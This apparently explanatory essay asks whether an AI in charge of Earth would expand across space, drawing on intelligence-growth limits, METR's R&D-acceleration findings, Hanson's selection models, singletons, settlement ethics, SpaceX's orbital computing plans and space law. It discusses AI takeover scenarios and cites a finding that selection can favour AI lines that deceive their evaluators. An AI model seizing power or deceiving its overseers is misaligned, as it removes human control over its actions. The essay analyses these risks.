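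d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is effort and *R* is recalcitrance. If the effort a system puts into improving itself rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise too, because a system would probably find the easiest improvements first. If effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate.

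Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence is about 22,000 after a century. If recalcitrance rises so that the system can never gain more than 0.2 a year, its intelligence is only about 18.

This difference matters a lot for the risk of a sudden takeover, but much less for expansion over billions of years. At 0.2 a year, the slower system's intelligence would be about 200,000 after a million years and still growing. Anyone who argues that growth would end has to show that there is a ceiling.

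Benthall looks for limits on one important ability, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. Benthall also argues that a system can't intelligently improve its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, because any good reason to change them would have to come from evidence. This last limit may matter less in practice, since researchers can try many designs and keep the ones that learn best.

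According to Benthall, a system trying to improve its predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and it can get neither just by rewriting its own software. Hutter similarly finds an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power is fixed. Benthall presents these limits as a reason to worry less about superintelligence, but they also give a machine that already controls the Earth a reason to acquire more matter, because it has few other ways to improve once its software is nearly perfect.

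An AI that acquires more matter for computing may not gain much intelligence from it. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so a program that examines every possible line of play needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. If it already used all the matter around one star, adding the matter around 10¹¹ more stars would let it look only about seven moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Cleverer programs skip most lines of play, and many problems are unlike chess, but it is clearly possible for a great deal more matter to add only a little skill.

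Moravec notes that faster minds experience the wait for a message as longer, because they have more thoughts while it travels. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so computers there could hardly take part in the moment-to-moment thinking of a machine at home, though they could run other minds. Hutter observes that adding individuals to a society need not make any of them more intelligent, and that larger groups don't clearly make better decisions. Expansion beyond the solar system would therefore do more to increase the number of minds than to improve any one of them.

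Intelligence might also have an absolute limit. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a perfect player, who never loses. Hutter uses a measure of intelligence based on an agent's average performance across all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Machines could keep getting closer to AIXI's score but could not exceed it.

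Hutter doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether intelligence appears to level off or explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a machine's score *I* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.999. If we measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it rises from 10 to 100, then to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but a tiny advantage near the top of that scale might still decide which of several rivals wins.

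### What present progress can show

AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR measures their progress with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the longest time horizon on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. It is doubling about every 3.6 months.

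METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes other companies' models. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

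This is the best evidence so far that Good was right about machines helping to design better machines. It also counts against the idea that recalcitrance is already rising fast enough to slow progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards if the supply of computers stayed fixed. A speedup of about twofold rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but researchers could still run short of computing power for experiments later.

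Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time is 33 and 41 times the companies' own figures.

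Even a steady trend is hard to interpret as growth in intelligence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past the easier range, which makes their recent progress more impressive. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the measure used, because no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of capability. Hutter's two scales also lack such units.

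The time horizon is growing about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, models could do tasks that would take a person more than 30 million years of uninterrupted work. That may happen, but the measure would mean very little by then, because nobody could time a person on such a task. The time horizon has grown at this pace for less than two years, during which companies have also bought more computers and found better ways to train models. The trend provides no evidence about what happens once a machine has found most of the available improvements or used up the matter within easy reach.

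AI companies also want their models to improve. People at Anthropic decide what the models should get better at and how much to spend on it. A machine in charge of the Earth would have to make those decisions itself, and it would have a reason to keep improving only if more intelligence helped it achieve its goals.

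## Selection in favour of those that expand

Nobody knows what goals a machine in charge of the Earth would have, but one argument for expansion does not depend on them. If some AIs or civilizations spread while others stay at home, the ones that spread will eventually hold nearly all settled space, even if there were very few of them at the start. Tegmark's claim that unambitious civilizations become irrelevant is a version of this argument.

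Suppose 990 out of 1,000 civilizations keep one star system each, and the other ten take a million each. The ten then hold 10,000,000 of the 10,000,990 occupied systems, or 99.99%. An occupied system chosen at random would almost certainly belong to an expanding civilization, even though 99% of civilizations never expanded.

Some astronomers have argued that selection works against expansion. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, and Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive ones would destroy themselves with their weapons. Such selection might remove most of the expanders, but it would change the result only if it removed all of them. If nine of the ten destroyed themselves before leaving home, the tenth would still hold 99.9% of the occupied systems.

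The argument describes which AIs hold settled space, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular AI will expand. If all we knew about an AI ruling the Earth was that it came from this population, we should put its chance of expanding at 1%. The 99.99% figure comes from counting star systems, and an AI that has just taken over the Earth has only one, whether or not it will go on to expand. To justify a higher chance, we would have to know something about its goals, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

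Civilizations that stay at home are not necessarily harmed. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that being outcompeted can mean either dying out or holding a shrinking share of a growing total. The 990 civilizations in the example still have everything they started with. Bostrom doubts that they could protect it forever, and he would consider even the shrinking share a disaster if the expanders did nothing worthwhile with the rest.

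### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson's paper models how colonists would behave after a very long period of selection. A colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds", which are spacecraft that found new colonies. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and far the seeds fly. After enough generations, the colonists at the front all come from lines that moved outward at the fastest pace any line could sustain, because every slower line has fallen behind.

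Small delays at each stop add up. Suppose colonists take 20 years to cross 10 light-years, at half the speed of light, and then spend 20 years building before they launch again. They advance 25,000 light-years in 100,000 years. A rival group that saves two years at each stop, by building only what it needs for the next launch, advances about 26,300 light-years in the same time. Long before then, the rivals will have taken the best stars ahead of the slower group.

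In Hanson's model, though, a colony first puts everything it produces back into growth, because if it launched as soon as it could, it would have very little to launch. If its resources grow by 10% a year and each year's delay makes a seed worth 5% less, it does better to wait. Once growth falls below 5%, it puts nearly everything into seeds at about the same time.

Almost all of these seeds die. Suppose that, on average, two seeds from each colony at the front survived to found new colonies. A colony could then launch slightly earlier, with fewer seeds, and still leave one successor. Its descendants would overtake everyone else's and form a new front. Hanson concludes that at a stable front, exactly one seed from each colony survives on average, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion.

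Tough seeds are extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk at every point along the way raises the survival rate to one in a million. A million tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

To stay at the front, colonists must avoid anything that slows them down. Hanson (2008) writes in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that they would devote few resources to luxuries and would neglect what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left. The 1998 paper compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, but they may ignore most of a star's light and mass if using them takes too long. Bostrom's sphere of machinery is different because his singleton has a use for the matter and no reason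 to leave it behind.

The colonists who stay behind may eventually matter more than those at the front. According to Hanson, a line of colonists could remain near the front for a long time while using a tiny fraction of its resources to leave settlers at some of the stars it passed. These settlers could fill the surrounding region and hold it against later arrivals, since he assumes that defending a star takes far fewer resources than conquering one. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving settlers, and it hardly affects what they do afterwards. The model may therefore predict how the front behaves much better than it predicts how most settled space is used.

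The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses a similar idea called the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent that wants to create happy people can compete in the same way as an agent that wants paperclips, and differ only in what it finally does with the resources it gains. If so, selection for speed may not favour any particular final goal, as long as the agents are patient.

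Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. This caution is reasonable, because the model assumes that technology has stopped improving, that developing neighbouring stars together brings little benefit, and that journeys are neither too hard nor too easy.

### An AI that copies its goals exactly

Selection among colonists requires that they differ, that their descendants resemble them, and that the differences affect how many descendants they leave. Taylor, Dorin and Korb write in *Digital Genesis* (2015) that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system with these features. The system doesn't have to be alive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for example, describes how researchers evolve programs inside computers.

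Hanson adds that there must be enough generations. Suppose that one kind of colonist leaves 1% more successors at the front in each generation than everyone else does. Its share of the front then grows as follows:

| Generations | Share if it starts at one half | Share if it starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.00011% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.00027% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 2.1% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9999% | 99.8% |

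*Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range settlement, which has few generations. Colonists who cross 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years go through 10,000 generations, enough for selection to favour those that expand. If each hop is 10,000 light-years, they go through only ten, and a 1% advantage makes almost no difference.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that colonization can't remain exponential, because each colonist takes up space. This limits the number of colonists but doesn't stop selection, which depends only on some kinds multiplying faster than others. One kind can therefore completely replace another even if the total population stays the same.

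A single AI that copies its goals exactly has perfect inheritance but no variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation from biology that shows why this matters:

change in average growth = (variance in growth ÷ average growth) + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose that half of all colonies leave two successors each and the other half leave four. The average is 3 and the variance is 1. If offspring are just like their parents, the average rises in the next generation by the variance divided by the average, which is one third, to 3.33. But if a slowly expanding AI copies itself exactly, so that every colony leaves two successors, there is no variation for selection to act on and copying introduces no change. The average then stays at 2 in every generation.

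Bostrom expects that advanced machines could make copying errors negligible. They could check each copy against the original, and encrypt it so that almost any random change would destroy it. He is less confident that they could prevent other kinds of change. Agents can come to want different things as they learn, grow or combine with one another, and preventing this might require a society to ban all experimentation. A probe solving unfamiliar problems thousands of light-years from home would almost certainly have to learn, so its goals might change too.

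Exact copying can also make selection stronger. In Harris's model of AIs that design their own successors, average growth can fall to zero, because nothing guarantees that an AI's successors will multiply as well as it did. Harris proves that growth reaches the highest attainable level if growth has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself. Faithful copying therefore strengthens selection among colonists that started out different, although it prevents selection if they all started out alike.

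Machines might also redesign themselves much faster than selection could change them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best behaviour is rare at first. Agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best ones adapt faster, as long as they learn effectively. But they move towards whatever target they use to judge the variants. If that target isn't growth, a longer search takes them away from the fastest-growing behaviour more quickly, and selection may be slow to bring them back. AIs that kept redesigning themselves to serve some modest goal could therefore stay modest for a long time, even with rivals.

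Selection doesn't always favour an all-out effort, either. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, every member of a line faces the same conditions, and only those who chose the right action for those conditions leave offspring. Suppose launching every seed is the right action in 90% of generations, and holding back is right in the other 10%. A line whose members always launch everything grows fastest until the first bad generation, which wipes it out. In the line that does best over time, 10% of members hold back. Hanson's results assume that seeds mostly face separate risks, and he says his model leaves out dangers that strike a whole region, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another wave of colonists.

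### A singleton has no competitors

Selection requires rivals, but Bostrom's most confident case for expansion concerns a singleton, which has none. The two arguments therefore cannot both apply to the same agent at the same time. A singleton that preferred not to expand could stay as it is without any rival outgrowing it.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) even presents the absence of competition as an advantage, because a singleton could avoid a race that would burn up the cosmic commons. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then be stable forever. If a singleton does form and remains stable, colonists from Earth may never face the selection that Hanson describes.

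One reply is that the singleton may have rivals elsewhere. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth isn't a singleton if there are independent space colonies or aliens within reach. An AI that feared aliens might expand to claim space before they did. It would then be acting on its own reasoning, as in Bostrom's argument, and selection would play a part only if the aliens existed. The aliens might not be able to take its home, however. Tegmark expects two superintelligent civilizations to have equally advanced technology by the time they meet, which would make conquest difficult. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there is nobody within reach.

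A singleton could also create its own rivals by expanding. If the goals of its distant copies drift apart, some will put more into growth than others, and their descendants will spread further. This drift could explain why a singleton would struggle to stop an expansion once it was under way, but it doesn't give the singleton a reason to start one.

Competition might shape AIs before any of them takes over. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI agents already meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other AIs. But at present people decide which systems get computers to run on. Companies keep the models that customers will pay for, and a desire to settle other stars doesn't make a model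 better at work such as programming.

More general traits could carry over from this stage. Harris shows that if an AI's line spreads partly through real ability and partly through deceiving its evaluators, selection will produce both. A tendency to collect computing power might spread in the same way. An AI that won such a contest would probably be good at gaining power, and it might value power for its own sake. But the contest would end once it had won, perhaps after a few dozen generations of models, far fewer than the thousands that shape Hanson's colonists.

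The winner of the contest might also have very little internal rivalry. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that, among software copies of human brains, selection would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. All of this is hard to predict. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk, says of a world with trillions of AIs that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on".

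### Whether anyone could hold expansion back

Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would like to avoid from conflicts with agents that enjoy racing. If all the colonists want resources for some further purpose, they all lose when they burn up stars to gain a little speed. Each would agree to go slower if it could trust the others to do the same, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements possible. Agents with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values want only to consume and grow as fast as possible. They would happily burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, so they have no reason to agree to slow down.

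The usual answer is to prevent such agents from arising, or at least from growing powerful. This might mean banning certain kinds of minds and limiting reproduction, military power or travel to other stars. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, but worries that it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. It could also leave a civilization defenceless against aliens without such limits.

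Bostrom argues that restraint on growth has to apply to everyone. A state that held back would lose ground to states that didn't, and selection would then act between states instead of within them. He concludes that only a singleton could avoid this. The singleton could be a single machine or government, but it could also be a moral code, if the code spread to everyone and its followers enforced it.

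According to Hanson, the crucial period begins when people or machines can first settle other stars. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, anyone who leaves without permission risks being overtaken by richer pursuers with better ships. As growth slows and technology stops improving, pursuit becomes much harder.

Suppose colonists 1,000 light-years from Earth break an agreement and head outward at half the speed of light. The news takes 1,000 years to reach Earth. If Earth immediately sends a fleet at 60% of the speed of light, it catches up 16,000 years after the colonists set off, when they are 9,000 light-years away. If the fleet can go no faster than the colonists, it never catches them. In either case, threats and rewards from Earth would have very little influence on them.

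But a singleton could enforce its rules without relying on Earth by building them into every probe, along with a guard that destroyed any probe that broke them. Hanson allows for something similar when he imagines colonists who all have nearly the same personality and work hard to prevent any variation in their neighbours, descendants and future selves. If they all wanted to expand slowly, he says, expansion would be slow. Light-speed delay would matter little because the guards would already be on the spot, but the arrangement would work only if they kept their own goals for millions of years.

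Coordination might also work within regions but not between them. In a mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai suggested each region would then concentrate its resources on its borders, where it faced competitors, and might leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

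Preventing all expansion would be simpler for an authority than keeping expansion slow, because the authority would have to watch only one solar system, where messages take hours instead of centuries. But it would have to stop every launch, since a single self-copying probe could start a wave of colonization.

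## Expansion as a goal people choose for AI

Stopping every launch is harder if people want the launches. An obedient AI would send probes to other stars if its owners asked it to, so the forecast of expansion does not depend on AI acting against its owners' wishes.

Very few people would have to want cosmic expansion for it to happen. If one person in a million wanted to settle other stars, that would be about 8,000 people. With capable, obedient AI, they could succeed even if everyone else was indifferent, as long as nobody stopped them, because one successful launch of a self-copying probe could be enough.

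In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI advisers could make settling the galaxy unattractive if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that there are also sober motives, such as keeping copies of life and knowledge somewhere safe. These motives support only modest expansion, though. Ivliev imagines a civilization launching about one 10-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, a far smaller project than dismantling stars.

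### The moral case for settling the stars

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes a well-known moral argument for expansion on a much larger scale. It says that stars are now "heating empty rooms" when their energy could support people living good lives, so every delay in settling space causes an enormous loss.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars, and that machines around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If people must be biological and ten billion live around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

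Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom thinks that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of the total, the same as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never settling them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion rather than delayed expansion.

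The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living. A galaxy full of paperclips would have no value by that standard, so the people most convinced by Bostrom's numbers have the most reason to fear a machine that expands for its own purposes.

### Objections to the moral case

Bostrom's argument depends on adding up well-being, so a happy life counts just as much however many others exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this can lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion. If ten billion people each have a well-being of 100, their total is one trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would have a total of two trillion and so count as the better population.

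On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom accepts that extinction would then be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease rather than an astronomical loss. But he argues that people alive today have perhaps a 1% chance of living long enough to benefit from settling space. If so, they have a reason to want new technology before they die of old age.

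This reply works only if one person can benefit from astronomical resources. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but suggests that future technology might let people use extra resources to live longer and enlarge their minds.

Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to leave a happy one uncreated. For them, settling space is mostly a danger. If only one in a billion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives were miserable, 10²⁹ people would live miserable lives.

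Calling an unused star a "waste" also assumes that it has no value. People who want to protect a desert or an icefield on Earth often value it for what it is, and they could feel the same about a canyon on Mars. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose limiting development to one eighth of the solar system. They worry that exponential growth gives little warning before it runs out of room. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles every 20 years, so it would go from using one eighth of the available material to all of it in 60 years.

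Other critics distrust conclusions that rest on such large numbers. By Bostrom's figures, an action with one chance in 10²⁰ of bringing settlement forward by a second would add a billion lives on average. It would then seem better than saving 100 million people alive today for certain, which few people can believe. One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but it is hard to say how small is small enough to ignore. In practice, nobody could tell whether an action made such a tiny chance larger or smaller.

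Thorstad points out that the future may also be short. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so Bostrom's totals require the risk to fall close to zero and stay there. Supporters of settlement reply that spreading out would reduce the risk. Their argument is convincing for risks like asteroids, but less so for a hostile AI that could send out its own probes.

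These objections weaken the case that people ought to expand, but they give much less reason to think people won't, because a few rich and powerful people who find the case convincing could be enough to make it happen.

### Plans for AI in orbit

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, already describes AI and expansion as one project. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote of making "a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and of carrying consciousness to the stars.

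SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" as humanity's next step. This civilization would reach Type II on the Kardashev scale, which means using the entire energy output of its star. According to the prospectus, a civilization on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them. There is also a commercial reason to expand into space. AI's demand for electricity is growing faster than power grids are, and solar panels in space can produce over five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground.

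In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use, to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "first step" towards Type II. In March, SpaceX and Musk's car company, Tesla, announced Terafab, a chip plant in Austin, Texas. Ivliev puts its target at about fifty times the world's AI chip production at the time, with roughly 80% of the output going to orbit.

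The targets are far ahead of anything the companies have built:

| Part of the plan | Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terafab | One terawatt of computing hardware a year | In June, a general framework with Tesla, but no agreed projects, timelines or spending |
| Satellite production | One gigawatt of computing a year by late 2027, perhaps 100 by 2030 | In November, plans for 6,000 racks of computers in 2027 |
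| Constellation | Up to one million satellites | Partial FCC approval in November |
| Launches | About a million tonnes a year, to deploy 100 gigawatts a year | About 7,400 tonnes in the company's whole history, up to March |

The production targets come from Uko's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026), and the rack order from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026). A week before Uko's report, the prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first computing satellites. The two dates are consistent only if the factory starts making satellites well before SpaceX launches them.

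Launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's newest rocket, if each carried 100 tonnes, or about 27 flights a day. SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches in total by March 2026, and Starship had made only test flights when the company filed the prospectus in June.

SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan. Musk's promises are also weak evidence because, according to Electrek (2026), he often makes grand announcements when his companies are raising money.

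Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the FCC's approval requires SpaceX to have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The company had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines.

SpaceX has competitors. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 as a research project to run its AI chips on groups of solar-powered satellites. It planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, a much smaller commitment than a million satellites.

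SpaceX's complete constellation would be a very small step towards using the whole Sun. Ivliev gives the average computing power of the first satellite design as about 120 kilowatts, so a million of them would use 120 gigawatts, or about one part in 3 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. SpaceX would need about three million billion years to use all of that output if it then added another 120 gigawatts every year, but only about a century if it doubled its capacity every two years.

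A shortage of electricity on Earth can explain the first million satellites, but it can explain a century of doublings only if people or machines keep finding uses for that much more computing. Even someone who wanted to use all the Sun's energy would not yet need another star. SpaceX's stated wish to reach the stars therefore comes from its mission, since its current business gives it little reason to go there.

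### Whether the forecast projects human habits onto machines

People who value endless growth may expect machines to value it too. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this criticism in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists find this believable, and imagine superintelligence as a form of unrestrained capitalism, because they know companies that pursue growth whatever harm it does.

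The science writer Adam Becker makes this criticism more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that visions of superintelligence and space empires belong to an ideology of technological salvation, which reduces every problem to one that technology can solve and suits the billionaires who promote it.

Leonardo Impett, reviewing Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in New Left Review, complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism. He objects to Tegmark's view that only the laws of physics should limit our ambition. He is also concerned that Tegmark makes people seem more like machines by treating the brain as a computer and life as information processing.

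Defenders of the forecast can reply that the instrumental argument does not depend on human psychology. Omohundro's chess robot gathers computers because they help it win, not because it is greedy. And even if technologists first thought of the idea because they worked in growing companies, that would not make it false.

This answers the objection that the theory assumes machines have human greed, but not the objection that it assumes they have goals like a company's. The strawberry AI covers the world only because its only goal is to have ever more strawberries. An AI that had to fill this week's orders would have no such reason to expand. The instrumental argument doesn't show that machines will have unbounded goals, and someone used to companies that always seek more profit might easily take such goals for granted.

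Chiang also argued that a person would stop to ask whether so many strawberries were a good idea, and that an AI unable to do so would lack an important kind of insight. This argument is less convincing, because a machine could understand that nobody wanted a planet of strawberries and still have no motive to stop.

Chiang's comparison can even support the forecast. If the machines are built by companies that always want to grow, and those companies set the machines' goals, the machines may pursue growth because their owners want it. Expansion would then depend on who owned the machines and what the law allowed them to do.

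### Who may claim resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory and makes them responsible for what their companies do there, but it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up. The United States has allowed this since 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humankind, but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

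The difference between owning material and owning territory makes sense for a small mine on the Moon, but it means little if machines take apart an entire asteroid, because whoever owns the material then has everything that was there.

The FCC's decision on SpaceX's satellites shows how narrow the present rules can be. Smith reports that the American Astronomical Society feared serious damage to astronomy, and that the FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The FCC also sets deployment deadlines so that companies can't hold frequencies without using them. These deadlines make sense for radio, but a similar rule for stars would reward whoever expanded fastest and encourage the kind of race Hanson describes.

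*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts and legislatures would still work at human speed. Agreement may also be easier now, when nobody knows which country or company would end up ahead.

One simple option is to give everyone an equal share. Four billion reachable galaxies divided among eight billion people is half a galaxy each, or roughly 50 billion stars. Anyone with a satiable goal could fully achieve it with far less, so most people would have little reason to fight over the division. Those with unbounded goals would still want everyone else's share. Equal shares also wouldn't protect places that people wanted to leave alone. That would require something like Elvis and Milligan's limit.

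Any of these rules would need enforcement. Governments can fine a company or refuse it a launch licence, but these powers would be useless after an AI takeover. While people are still in charge, governments could also require developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with unauthorized launches, much as developers now train models to refuse to help make biological weapons. Anyone who obtained a capable model without that training could still ignore the rule.

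## How machines would spread and where physics stops them

An unauthorized launch could start a wave of colonization only if the probe survived the journey, stopped at its destination and built copies of itself there.

### One cycle of a self-copying probe

In 1984, the physicist Robert Forward proposed propelling spacecraft by aiming a huge solar-powered laser at a very thin reflective sail. The laser stays behind, so the craft doesn't have to carry the fuel that gets it up to speed. Forward calculated that people could reach Alpha Centauri, about four light-years away, in 40 years. Tegmark replaces the passengers with a "seed probe", a robot that needs no air, food or living space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, says small probes suit fast interstellar missions because a lighter craft needs less energy.

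When the probe arrives, it has to brake, land on an asteroid or planet, and mine it. Tegmark suggests that the probe then build an antenna and receive detailed blueprints from home instead of carrying them. If the probe takes 20 years to cross ten light-years, its owners can keep improving the blueprints for ten years after the launch, because their message takes only ten years to arrive. The probe then builds factories and lasers and sends new seed probes to other stars.

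In Tegmark's example, the probe spends 20 years crossing ten light-years and another ten years building, so the settled region expands at an average of a third of the speed of light. Slower building would greatly reduce that speed. Robert Freitas designed a 500-tonne self-copying probe in 1980 that would need 500 years to make a copy. With hops of the same length, it would advance at less than 2% of the speed of light.

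Launching a small probe takes surprisingly little energy. A 10-kilogram probe, the size Ivliev imagines, has this much energy at 1% of the speed of light, or 3 million metres a second:

½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes about 45 trillion joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in twelve and a half hours. A real launcher would need more because it would waste some of the energy. At that speed, the probe would take 1,000 years to cross ten light-years. At half the speed of light it would take only 20, but launching it would require about 3,100 times as much energy.

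A probe is harder to stop than to launch because there is no laser at the destination to slow it down. If it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel with it, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task that someone can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Based on examples like this, they assume a "replicator" of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They treat Freitas's figure of 500 tonnes as the upper limit.

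The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines build it by taking Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power the mining, and the machines turn the mined material into collectors, which power faster mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit, and that half of the planet is usable. On those assumptions, the job takes 31 years, and the machines take apart most of Mercury in the last four.

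The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg compare several ways of braking:

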